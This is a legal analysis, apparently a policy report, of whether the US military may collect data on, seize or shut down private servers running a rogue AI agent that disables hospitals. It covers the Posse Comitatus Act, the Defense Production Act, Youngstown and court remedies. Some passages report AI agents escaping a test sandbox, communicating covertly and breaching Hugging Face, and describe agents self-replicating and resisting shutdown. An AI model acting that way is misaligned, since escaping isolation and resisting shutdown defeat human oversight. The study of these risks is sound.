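Several other laws restrict data collection, but complying with them does not by itself satisfy the Posse Comitatus Act. The Ninth Circuit found a violation in *Dreyer* even though Dreyer did not claim that the Navy had infringed his Fourth Amendment rights. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, opening publicly shared files is not a search. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications and cloud companies may give the government and sets the procedures for demanding it, but it does not authorize the military to investigate crimes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a special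 court approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the country. An order from that court would help the government show a military or foreign affairs purpose, but an AI agent acting on no one's orders would fit the statute poorly. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence agencies, allows them to give law enforcement some technical help, but it cannot create an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. This limit matters for the National Security Agency, which the Brennan Center lists among the Defense Department's intelligence components. The Center also concludes that the department's 2024 changes to its rules on intelligence help for civilian authorities gave the military no new domestic powers.

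### Three ways to get the data

**Scanning two states.** Suppose Cyber Command sends a query to every internet address in Virginia and Ohio and records which machines reply the way the AI agent would. Like Logan's search, this would cover whole states and mostly civilian computers. But Cyber Command would be looking for a program and would not compel anyone to do anything. If it used the results only to warn owners, a court could reasonably distinguish *Dreyer*, though Cyber Command would still need authority for the mission. If it also kept a list of customers for the FBI to investigate, a court would have little basis for distinguishing the case.

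Whether a scan is lawful also depends on its method. A query that reads only what a machine sends to anyone who connects to it resembles looking at shared files. Guessing a password or exploiting a flaw to get inside is much more likely to be a search, and may violate the hacking statute. The military could avoid most of these problems by giving the agent's hash values and other identifying details to a civilian body, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to run the scan. Silverman observed that anyone with the right software could have done Logan's search. If the same is true of a scan for the agent, there is less reason for the military to run it.

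If a Cyber Command officer ordered the company renting out the Virginia servers to hand over its customer logs, that would be an exercise of compulsory military power. Cyber Command also does not appear to have any general power to subpoena civilian companies. A request would not be compulsory, provided the company could refuse without being punished.

Having the FBI send the demand for the military might not solve the problem. The FBI issued the subpoena for Dreyer's name at the Navy's request, and the Ninth Circuit still found a violation. It would be safer for the FBI to decide what its own investigation needs, obtain the logs through the proper legal process and study them itself. It could then give the military the technical details that network defenders need, such as the network addresses the agent is using, but not the customers' names.

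**Receiving logs that the company volunteers** is the easiest case under the Posse Comitatus Act, because the company starts the exchange and the military compels no one. Under a 2001 Army intelligence memorandum, "merely receiving information does not constitute 'collection'", but receiving it "for use" does, according to FAS's *US Army*. A team that wants the logs in order to stop the agent plainly intends to use them, so it would be collecting information under the memorandum. However, the memorandum interpreted an Army regulation, not the Posse Comitatus Act.

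The company may face more legal risk than the military does. The Stored Communications Act generally bars the company from volunteering customer data to the government, but it may disclose relevant data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. Disabled hospitals would probably qualify as such an emergency. Disclosing a year of billing records for every customer in the building would be hard to justify, and the company would have a much weaker case for using the exception once the hospitals were working again.

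Suppose a military analyst is using the volunteered logs to trace the agent's copies and notices that a customer in Ohio typed the command that launched it. The analyst could tell the FBI under the shore patrol reasoning. If the analyst then searched the logs for what else that customer had done, the work would start to resemble Logan's.

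## May the military seize or shut down private computing hardware?

The military usually may not seize or shut down private computing hardware unless the owner agrees. Otherwise, it would need a law that lets the government take or stop the hardware, and separate permission for soldiers to do the work. A president could easily have such a law but lack permission to use soldiers. No federal statute plainly lets the government switch off a private data centre in peacetime. The closest statute works through orders from civilian officials to companies.

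### The steel mills

The leading case on seizing private property in an emergency is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops, because nearly all weapons contain steel. A few hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The order gave the Army no particular role, and the Secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government.

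The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an Act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes let a president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met those conditions. Its lawyers called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow emergency seizures in labour disputes.

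The government fell back on the president's constitutional powers, including his command of the armed forces. It cited cases upholding commanders' broad powers in a theatre of war. Black answered that keeping steel mills open at home was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

The six justices in the majority disagreed about when a president could seize property. All five who joined Black wrote separately, and only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure, according to Louis Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. Justice Tom Clark, for example, thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had not laid down a procedure, but he voted against Truman because Congress had laid one down.

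Later courts have relied most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. He sorted presidential actions into three categories, which Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes:

- When Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on the circumstances.
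- When the action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied, the president's power is at its weakest. He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category of presidential power. He wrote that commanding the Army and Navy does not make the president commander of the country's industries, and he cited the ban on using the Army to execute the laws as an example of Congress's control over troops at home.

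In the example incident, the president's lawyers would look for a statute that covers the Virginia and Ohio servers. If they failed, they could argue that Congress has never considered a runaway AI agent, which would put the president in the zone of twilight. The data centre's owner would reply that Congress has passed several laws about taking over factories and communications in emergencies, and that a president who ignores their conditions is in Truman's position. That reply is strong if the government wants to occupy the building and run it, but weaker if officials only want to cut power to some machines for a day, because Congress has said much less about that.

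### Five powers that come close

| Power | What the president may do | What the president must find or declare | Does it reach a US data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | That the order promotes the national defence | Probably, through an order to the operator |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Take over a plant that fails to fill a military order | That national security requires prompt delivery | Hardly ever |
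| Section 706, wire communication | Close or take control of facilities | A state or threat of war | Its network equipment, and arguably its servers |
| Section 706, radio | Close or take control of stations | War, public peril, disaster or another national emergency | Only its radio equipment |
| Emergency economic powers | Block the use or transfer of property | A national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Only where a foreign country or person has an interest |

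Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that presidents could direct industry during the Korean War. Title II let the president requisition property (take it for government use and pay for it). Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The three surviving titles cover priorities and allocations (Title I), loans and purchases (Title III), and definitions and miscellaneous powers (Title VII).

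The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Title I gives the government two powers. The priorities power, which the Pentagon uses routinely, requires a company to fill the government's orders first for something it already sells. The allocations power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for the national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to ration metals such as copper and aluminium.

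The Act's text fairly clearly covers data centres. Its definition of "facilities" includes most buildings, along with services connected with their use. Its definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, which would cover hospitals. Commerce Department regulations describe allocation orders that stop a company from making a product or prohibit the use of a facility. The department could therefore order the Virginia operator to stop providing servers to one customer, or to keep a whole hall of servers switched off.

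The owner's best objection is that "allocate" means sharing out something scarce, and servers are not scarce in this case. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find a material "scarce and critical" before an order can control its general distribution in the civilian market. An order covering a few hundred identified servers probably does not control general distribution, and so would not require that finding. A judge might still doubt that Congress meant a rationing law to be used to shut down hardware. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive branch claims vast power based on ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

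If officials changed the locks and ran the building themselves, the owner could also argue that they were using Title I to revive the Title II power that Congress let expire. That history is slightly less damaging to the government than the history in *Youngstown*, where Congress had voted down a seizure power. But it is still a good reason for the government to give the operator an order and leave it in possession.

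Willfully disobeying an order under the Act is punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. The Act also protects companies that comply from customers who sue over the disruption, and an operator worried about lawsuits might value that protection more than avoiding the penalty. Officials would have to go to court to enforce an order, because the Act does not let them enter by force.

Congress keeps renewing the Act for short periods, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of a stopgap law, moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). If the Act lapsed again during an AI incident, the government would lose its most useful statute. A House bill would renew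 the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. This limit would probably delay an order only for the time it takes to sign a declaration.

Recently, the government has used the Defense Production Act mostly to fund projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes grants for coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline, including $42 million for the pipeline in October.

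The other statute that Truman bypassed is still in force as 50 U.S.C. 3816. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized solely for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If a company refuses the order or fails to fill it on time, the president may immediately take possession of its plant and operate it through any government agency, in return for fair compensation.

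This power mentions possession and does not require a declared emergency, but it lets the government keep a plant producing, and officials in the example incident want the machines to stop. A lesser problem is that the statute covers plants that produce "articles or materials", while a data centre mostly sells a service.

Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, is the nearest thing in American law to an internet kill switch. Congress extended it to wire communication in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. Once the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he may have any wire communication facility closed, have its equipment removed, or let any government department use or control it, in which case the owner is entitled to compensation.

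The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the equipment and services "incidental" to a transmission. A data centre's routers and fibre connections fit that definition. Its servers are harder to classify, because a machine that runs an AI agent is mainly computing, though it also sends and receives messages. Officials might not need to show that the servers are covered, because cutting the building's connections would stop the agent from copying itself to machines elsewhere, even if it kept running inside.

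The larger obstacle is that this power requires a proclaimed threat of war. A foreign state's attack on hospitals could support such a proclamation, but a crime or a malfunction could not. The separate power over radio applies in any proclaimed national emergency, but it covers only radio stations and certain navigation devices. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre's Wi-Fi brings it under the radio power, but that would be a weak basis for closing the whole building.

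The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions and freeze property after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property. In 2015, President Obama used the Act to declare an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad.

If a company in another country had rented the Virginia servers, the government could freeze its rights under the rental contract, and the American operator would have to stop serving it. The Act would not apply if the customer lived in Ohio and had no foreign backer. The president may confiscate property, rather than just freeze it, only during armed hostilities or after an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and only from foreigners who took part in or helped with the attack, so the president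 could not use the Act to confiscate the American owner's building.

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the only one of these powers that could readily justify an order to the operator before anyone knew the cause of the incident, because its use does not depend on whether the threat is foreign, criminal or accidental.

### Two confrontations with Anthropic

The government tried to control a leading AI company twice in 2026, and on both occasions it relied on civilian law.

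On 24 February, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI system, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company.

Rozenshtein thinks the legality of such an order would depend on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was changing only the conditions of sale, which the allocations power seems to allow. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the product, and that it sells no unrestricted version. An order to retrain Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product, and Title I does not clearly let the government demand products a company does not make.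 Retraining would also raise a free speech question, since it could force the company to express values it rejects.

An order to disconnect a customer would be easier to defend. Data-centre operators suspend accounts for abuse or unpaid bills, so the government would be demanding something the company regularly does. The free speech argument would also be much weaker.

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued an order under the Act. The episode is better evidence of how officials use a disputed power than of what the power covers. As Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Rozenshtein expected a company given a formal order to comply under protest and ask a court to block the order, much as the steel companies had.

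On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave the related Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Oren Perez (2026) writes that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. He cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take down Fable.

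The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It restored access in stages after training a filter to block the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Perez finds that the executive order on frontier AI signed a week earlier did not provide one.

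This is the best recent evidence that a civilian order can stop a major AI service within hours without anyone entering a building. It is weaker evidence that the order was lawful, since no court appears to have ruled on it. The order worked because Anthropic controlled the models and chose to comply, but export controls would do little about copies of an agent on servers whose owners do not know it is there.

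Perez concludes that no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system that is already running. Officials therefore have to adapt powers that Congress created for steel, telegraphs and exports.

### Warrants and compensation

A statute would not remove the constitutional limits. Under the Fourth Amendment, the government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it. In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a family's mobile home that workers hauled away while deputies stood by, even though nobody had searched it. Carrying off a server is plainly a seizure, and remotely locking its owner out probably is too.

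Seizures must be reasonable, which usually requires a warrant, but emergencies are an exception. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court accepted that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building. An AI agent that was shutting down hospital equipment might similarly justify acting against a particular machine without a warrant. The exception would end once the immediate danger passed, and it would not justify seizing all the hardware in a data centre because one customer's servers were dangerous.

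The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Whether the owner gets paid depends a good deal on what officials do with the hardware:

- **Running it.** In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had taken over a coal mine during the Second World War to avert a strike. It had to pay for the operating losses it caused.
- **Ordering it to stop.** In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the government had ordered gold mines to close during the war so that their workers and equipment could go elsewhere. The owners got nothing, because the government never took possession of the mines.
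- **Destroying it to keep it from an enemy.** In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Army had blown up oil depots in Manila as Japanese troops approached in December 1941. The Court refused compensation for the depots, although the Army had paid for the fuel.

These cases give officials a financial reason to order a shutdown instead of taking the hardware. The owner could then lose several days of business and have no claim to compensation. An owner whose property the government took without legal authority could be even worse off. In the steel case, the Supreme Court doubted that the companies could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure, and it treated this as a reason to decide the case quickly.

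*Caltex* is limited precedent for a military commander who wants to destroy servers before an AI agent spreads, because it concerned who should pay for property destroyed in a city about to fall to an invading army. An older case, *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), is closer to the commander's choice. During the Mexican-American War, an Army officer forced a trader to bring his wagons along with the troops, and the trader lost his goods. The Court held that a commander may take private property only when the danger is immediate and the need too urgent for delay, and the officer personally had to pay the trader. It also said that judges should consider the facts as they appeared to the officer at the time. That would help a commander who reasonably but wrongly believed that a foreign army was behind the agent more than one who had no idea who was behind it.

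### Why soldiers are a separate problem

Taking hardware from an unwilling owner is clearly an exercise of compulsory power, and every list of forbidden activities includes seizure. Even the narrow definition of law execution that the Justice Department proposed in the Los Angeles appeal includes carrying out warrants. If a judge authorized the FBI to seize the Virginia servers and soldiers removed them, the government would lose even under its own definition.

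A statute that lets the government shut down private hardware can also create a Posse Comitatus Act problem if soldiers enforce it. Suppose the Commerce Department orders the Ohio operator to shut down, the operator refuses, and soldiers turn off the machines. The order gives the government a basis for the shutdown, but the soldiers are enforcing a statute against a civilian, which is what executing the laws means. Without an order or statute, they might not be executing any law, but the president would then lack statutory authority, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

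A seizure statute could solve this by expressly mentioning troops. One subsection of section 706 does so, allowing the president to use the armed forces during a war against people who obstruct communications by physical force or threats, but this does not fit an AI agent. The other provisions are vaguer. Section 706 allows control by "any department of the Government", and section 3816 allows operation through any agency. Both phrases include the Defense Department, but they do not necessarily allow soldiers to use force against the owner, particularly since the Justice Department has long held that general wording is not "express" enough.

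The government has some historical support. In April 1944, after the retailer Montgomery Ward defied a wartime labour ruling, President Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over its Chicago operations, and soldiers carried the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. No court appears to have decided whether that use of soldiers complied with the Posse Comitatus Act. The seizure is also a poor model for peacetime, because the country was fighting a world war and a recent statute allowed some plant seizures.

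Three things could change the answer.

If the president validly invoked the Insurrection Act, soldiers could carry out a seizure that the FBI could lawfully have made. The Act would not clearly give the president any new power over the property of a bystander, such as the data centre's owner.

A foreign attack could bring the work under the military purpose doctrine, especially if the agent was attacking military systems from the Virginia servers. The president's constitutional argument would be strongest here, since repelling attacks is a core part of commanding the armed forces. *Youngstown* still limits that argument, because the Court refused to stretch the "theater of war" to cover factories at home even though the country was at war in 1952. The government would have to show that the servers were part of the attack, not just property useful in responding to it.

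The simplest change is for the operator that owns the equipment to consent, because soldiers it invites to disconnect that equipment would not be seizing it. Its consent may not cover servers that customers rent, so the operator should decide which machines to turn off and notify those customers.

### What a shutdown would physically require

Legal power over hardware is useful only if someone can find the hardware and switch it off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the main steps in an emergency. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

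Responders must first find which physical machines the AI system is running on, for example by tracing its internet address. They must also stop it from getting more resources, perhaps by having cloud companies and online financial services verify their customers. Then they can turn the machines off. Barnett and colleagues consider this "relatively technically straightforward" if the system is only in data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could do it if the system has spread to large numbers of personal computers. They suggest further research on last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics across a wide area.

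Those last resorts would be far harder to justify legally than switching off a server, and none of the statutes above comes close to authorizing a military pulse weapon. Such a weapon would destroy the property of thousands of people uninvolved in the incident, and it could easily kill hospital patients.

Barnett and colleagues rate controls for whole data centres as technically ready, but give the lowest rating to chips that could report their location or enforce limits on their own use. For now, a shutdown order would depend on the operator's records of which customer is using which machine.

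An AI agent may also resist. Perez argues that this separates AI from trains and chemical plants, where only momentum or chemistry works against the operator. In the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security staff and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

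That order of events is encouraging for the example incident, where nobody knows the cause for 72 hours. Hugging Face could protect itself before anyone had explained the attack, and it needed no warrant or soldiers to do so. But it was defending its own systems and did not have to switch off the machines that the attack came from.

Perez also had two AI models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, they mostly lacked legal authority in cases of fraud, deepfakes and similar harms, and technical means in cases of physical harm or systems that act on their own. The classifications rely heavily on judgements about what might have happened, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a new power to order shutdowns would not be enough for an incident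 like this one.

### The Virginia and Ohio servers

Officials who wanted the servers off would have three main options.

| | Soldiers | FBI agents with a warrant | An order to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the hardware | Needs a separate source | The warrant, for the items it names | Title I of the Defense Production Act, probably |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Violation if the owner objects and no exception applies | No violation | No violation |
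| Must the cause be known? | Usually, to show a military purpose | Someone must probably have committed a crime | No |
| Technical knowledge of the site | Little | Some | The most |
| Main weakness | Legal authority | Disruption to other customers | The operator may refuse or go to court |

A warrant is the most legally secure way to seize hardware. A judge can authorize agents to seize evidence of a crime or property used to commit one, and a rented server could be both. As with a warrant to delete code remotely, the warrant's legal basis would weaken if engineers found strong evidence of a malfunction.

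Federal agents can also do a lot of damage when they seize hardware. In June 2011, the FBI searched a data centre in Reston, Virginia, for equipment used by one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne. The agents took whole racks, which knocked unrelated websites offline. If the racks in the example incident also held a hospital's records, a raid could make the emergency worse.

A court could reduce that risk by ordering the operator to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge require a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Judges have been less willing to make companies build something new. In a case that Rozenshtein discusses, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. Disconnecting a rented server is more like the telephone company's task, because the operator already has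 the tools and staff.

The order to the operator has the clearest practical advantages. The operator knows which account is renting the servers, which racks they are in and who else depends on them. It could cut the agent's network connections, copy the machines' memory for investigators, and then shut them down. Cutting the power immediately would erase the memory, including possible clues about where the other copies had gone.

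If the operator's contract lets it suspend an account that is attacking others, a phone call from the FBI might be enough, without an order. Suppose the Virginia operator agrees within an hour, but the Ohio operator refuses because it thinks the government has identified the wrong servers. Commerce could then issue an order under Title I while the FBI applied for a warrant. Officials could also ask the networks that connect the Ohio data centre to the internet to block traffic from the suspect addresses. Because the operator might be right, a quick hearing before a judge would be worth the delay if the agent was not spreading.

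Soldiers might be useful if the agent had taken over the Ohio building's control systems and the operator's engineers could not shut the machines down remotely. A military team could help the engineers disconnect the electrical supply, at the operator's invitation and under its direction. If the operator still objected, FBI agents or marshals should lead the entry. A shortage of civilian engineers would be a reason to borrow the military's tools and advice, but a seizure by soldiers would still not count as indirect assistance.

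None of these routes would deal with the copies in the 40 company networks. Some of those copies may be on machines that run hospital pharmacies or patient monitors. Perez compares this kind of problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the accident operators are trying to prevent. Hospital engineers would have to move patients' records and equipment to backup systems, then switch off the infected machines one at a time, in a sequence that a shutdown order from Washington could not specify.

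## What happens if the military crosses the line?

Probably nobody would go to prison, and any court ruling would probably come after the operation was over. The law provides several remedies when the armed forces do police work unlawfully, but most have rarely succeeded, and few could take effect within the example incident's 72 hours.

### Criminal prosecution

Prosecutors almost never use the Posse Comitatus Act. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service found no officially reported prosecution in the Act's 140 years, although it thought there had been two shortly after Congress passed it. The 2000 edition of its report had said there were none.

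This record is unsurprising, because only the Justice Department can bring charges, and it is part of the same executive branch that sends the troops. Its lawyers may have approved the deployment. A later administration could prosecute, generally within five years of the offense, but the president who gave the order could pardon everyone involved before leaving office. In a civil case, Judge Breyer found that the government had willfully broken the Act in Los Angeles, but no criminal charges appear to have followed.

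### The president's immunity

*Trump v. United States* (2024) made it much harder to prosecute a president under the Act. Donald Trump faced charges over his efforts to overturn the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity for using "core constitutional powers", at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for private acts. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that the case would not endanger the authority and functions of the executive branch. Courts also may not examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, which would help a president who used an AI incident as a pretext to get into his opponents' servers.

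The Court did not discuss domestic deployments. Mirasola expects courts applying its reasoning to hold that a former president cannot be prosecuted under the Posse Comitatus Act if he had another lawful basis for the deployment. Such a basis would be easy to find, given how many statutes and inherent powers presidents have relied on.

There is a good argument against this result. The government would call commanding troops a core power. But the Court took its idea of core powers from Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case, and Jackson cited the ban on using the Army to execute the laws as an example of Congress's control. On that view, the president would have presumptive immunity at most.

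History also supports applying the Act to the president. Mirasola notes that a leading supporter of the Act said it was meant to reach from the commander in chief down to the lowest officer. When Senator Lazarus Powell of Kentucky proposed in 1864 to make it a crime to station troops near polling places, even his opponents accepted that Congress could impose criminal penalties on a president's use of the military. Mirasola finds these arguments strong but doubts that the current Supreme Court would accept them.

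Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor whom Mirasola quotes, thinks the ruling changed relatively little, because a president determined to evade the criminal law already had many ways to do so. Mirasola partly agrees, because Congress and executive branch lawyers had made wide domestic use of troops possible long before 2024. The prosecution record also supports Goldsmith, since no prosecutor had ever charged a president under the Act. The threat of prosecution may still have made some presidents more cautious, but that effect is nearly impossible to measure.

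The immunity protects only against criminal prosecution. It does not make an unlawful order lawful, and judges can still block officials from carrying it out.

### Do subordinates share the immunity?

The Court also did not decide whether the president's immunity extends to the officers who carry out his orders. Mirasola expects the executive branch to argue that it does, at least for military deployments. The argument has some practical appeal, because a president could hardly act boldly if his subordinates expected to go to prison for obeying him.

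Mirasola replies that extending the immunity would conflict with the earlier cases the majority relied on. In 1982, for example, the Court gave presidents absolute immunity from damages for official acts but gave their aides only more limited protection. Mirasola also replies that the Court has long recognized, including in *Laird v. Tatum*, Americans' resistance to military involvement in civilian affairs. The first reply is stronger, because the remark in *Laird* describes a tradition and does not set a rule about immunity.

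An older case also points against extending the immunity. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a Navy captain personally liable for damages after he seized a ship on instructions from President John Adams's administration that went further than Congress allowed. The case did not involve a crime, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a president's order protects whoever obeys it.

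Even without immunity, subordinates would have a good defence if they honestly believed the order was lawful, because the Act punishes only willful violations. The Act also applies to whoever "uses" part of the armed forces, which fits the official who sends a cyber team better than the sergeant who carries out the operation.

### Orders of doubtful legality

Military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit an obvious crime. A service member who refuses any other order takes a serious risk, because a military judge decides only later whether the refusal was justified. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a peacekeeping mission because he thought the order was illegal. The judge ruled the order lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

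Obeying an order is usually safer for a service member than refusing it, because a member who follows an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

Suppose six hours into the example incident, a commander orders a team to delete the AI agent from the networks of the six companies that refused help. The commander says a foreign state launched the agent and lawyers have approved the operation. The order may violate the Posse Comitatus Act, but a sergeant who cannot see the intelligence would have trouble telling. The sergeant should ask what legal authority the order relies on, request the order in writing, and consult a military lawyer. If the commander then confirms the order, obeying it would probably carry less legal risk than refusing. An order to search the companies' email for critics of the president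 would be much easier to recognize as illegal.

Mirasola thinks the 2024 ruling puts service members in an untenable position. A president may be able to give a criminal order without risking prosecution, while subordinates must still refuse it if it is patently unlawful. He predicts that they will have every incentive to obey any order with a "colorable basis" in law. Much of that incentive predates the ruling, since military law already favoured obedience and presidents could already issue pardons. But Mirasola is right that the ruling makes the legal burden on presidents and subordinates more unequal.

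### Damages and suppression of evidence

People harmed by unlawful military policing can sue for damages, but no court appears to have awarded any for a violation of the Act, and some courts have held that the Act gives private individuals no right to sue. In *Bissonette*, the Eighth Circuit allowed victims to sue the responsible officers personally under the Fourth Amendment, reasoning that a violation of the Act could also be an unreasonable search or seizure. The Supreme Court has since made such suits nearly impossible, most recently in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), where it refused to allow a similar claim against a Border Patrol agent.

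The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government only for harm that its employees cause while acting within the scope of their jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service, an employee who violates the Posse Comitatus Act may be acting outside that scope, which can give the government a defence. A hospital that proved soldiers had unlawfully wiped its servers could therefore undermine its own claim for compensation.

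Criminal defendants invoke the Act more often than anyone else, usually to exclude evidence. Most fail, as Dreyer eventually did. But courts in three states have excluded evidence from military undercover agents who targeted civilian drug dealers with no military connection. Excluding evidence would not help the hospital, and it would be irrelevant if the cause was a malfunction and there was nobody to prosecute.

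### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general investigate misconduct within government departments, and service members can report violations to them without going through their commanders. Inspectors general can publish findings and recommend changes, but they cannot order an operation to stop, and none appears to have ended a domestic deployment. The Secretary of Defense may block the department's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence when national security requires it, though Congress must receive notice. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

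Congress can refuse to pay for a deployment that crosses the line. This power has worked at least once, in the funding dispute that produced the Posse Comitatus Act. President Hayes had to call a special session in 1877 to get money for the Army, and the House won the restriction it wanted the next year.

That success took more than a year, and a president can now veto a funding restriction, in which case overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress would also have less leverage over a cyber operation than over a long deployment of thousands of troops, because a small team with existing equipment needs little new money. Congress's best opportunity would be to restrict funds before an incident.

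### How fast can a court act?

Injunctions have recently been the most effective remedy. In 2025, federal judges blocked National Guard deployments in California, Oregon and Illinois. Appeals courts paused some of those orders, but the troops left Los Angeles on 15 December. On 31 December, Trump announced that he was giving up on deploying the Guard in the three states over state officials' objections, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

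These victories would be less useful against Cyber Command because they mostly relied on the limits on federalizing the Guard, which do not apply to regular troops. A state that wanted to stop a regular cyber team would probably have to rely on the Posse Comitatus Act, and the only injunction from the 2025 cases based on that Act, Breyer's, never took effect.

The Los Angeles litigation gives a rough measure of the delay. The dates below come mainly from the Clearinghouse and States United's *Backgrounder*.

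| Event | Date | Days after the deployment order |
|---|---|---|
| President orders the Guard into federal service | 7 June 2025 | 0 |
| California sues | 9 June | 2 |
| Judge orders the Guard's return; appeals court pauses the order | 12 June | 5 |
| Posse Comitatus trial begins | 11 August | 65 |
| Judge finds a violation | 2 September | 87 |
| Appeals court pauses the injunction | 4 September | 89 |
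| Troops leave Los Angeles | 15 December | 191 |
| Appeals court rules on the Guard call-up | 23 October 2026 | 503 |

Breyer took about 87 days to find a Posse Comitatus violation, 29 times the length of the three-day example incident. The appeal ruling in October 2026 took almost six times as long again and did not decide that question. The Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2026) put the appeal on that question on hold and requires a progress report only every 60 days.

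Part of the delay came from the need for evidence. A judge can decide whether a president had grounds to call up the Guard largely from the order and conditions in the city, but a Posse Comitatus claim usually depends on what the troops did. In June, California could not yet prove that they had broken the Act or were likely to. On 24 June, Breyer ordered the government to hand over documents, photographs and internal reports, and let the state's lawyers question officials under oath. The Justice Department objected that it had had "no opportunity to respond", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom v. Trump judge orders L.A. troop deployment records handed over* (2025). The trial began seven weeks after Breyer's order. In a cyber operation, much of the evidence would be in military computer logs, and the government would probably argue that they were classified.

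Courts can move much faster when they already know the case. On 4 October 2025, a judge blocked the deployment of Oregon's Guard in Portland. The administration responded by sending Guard members from other states. Oregon and California went back to the same judge, who blocked those deployments the next day.

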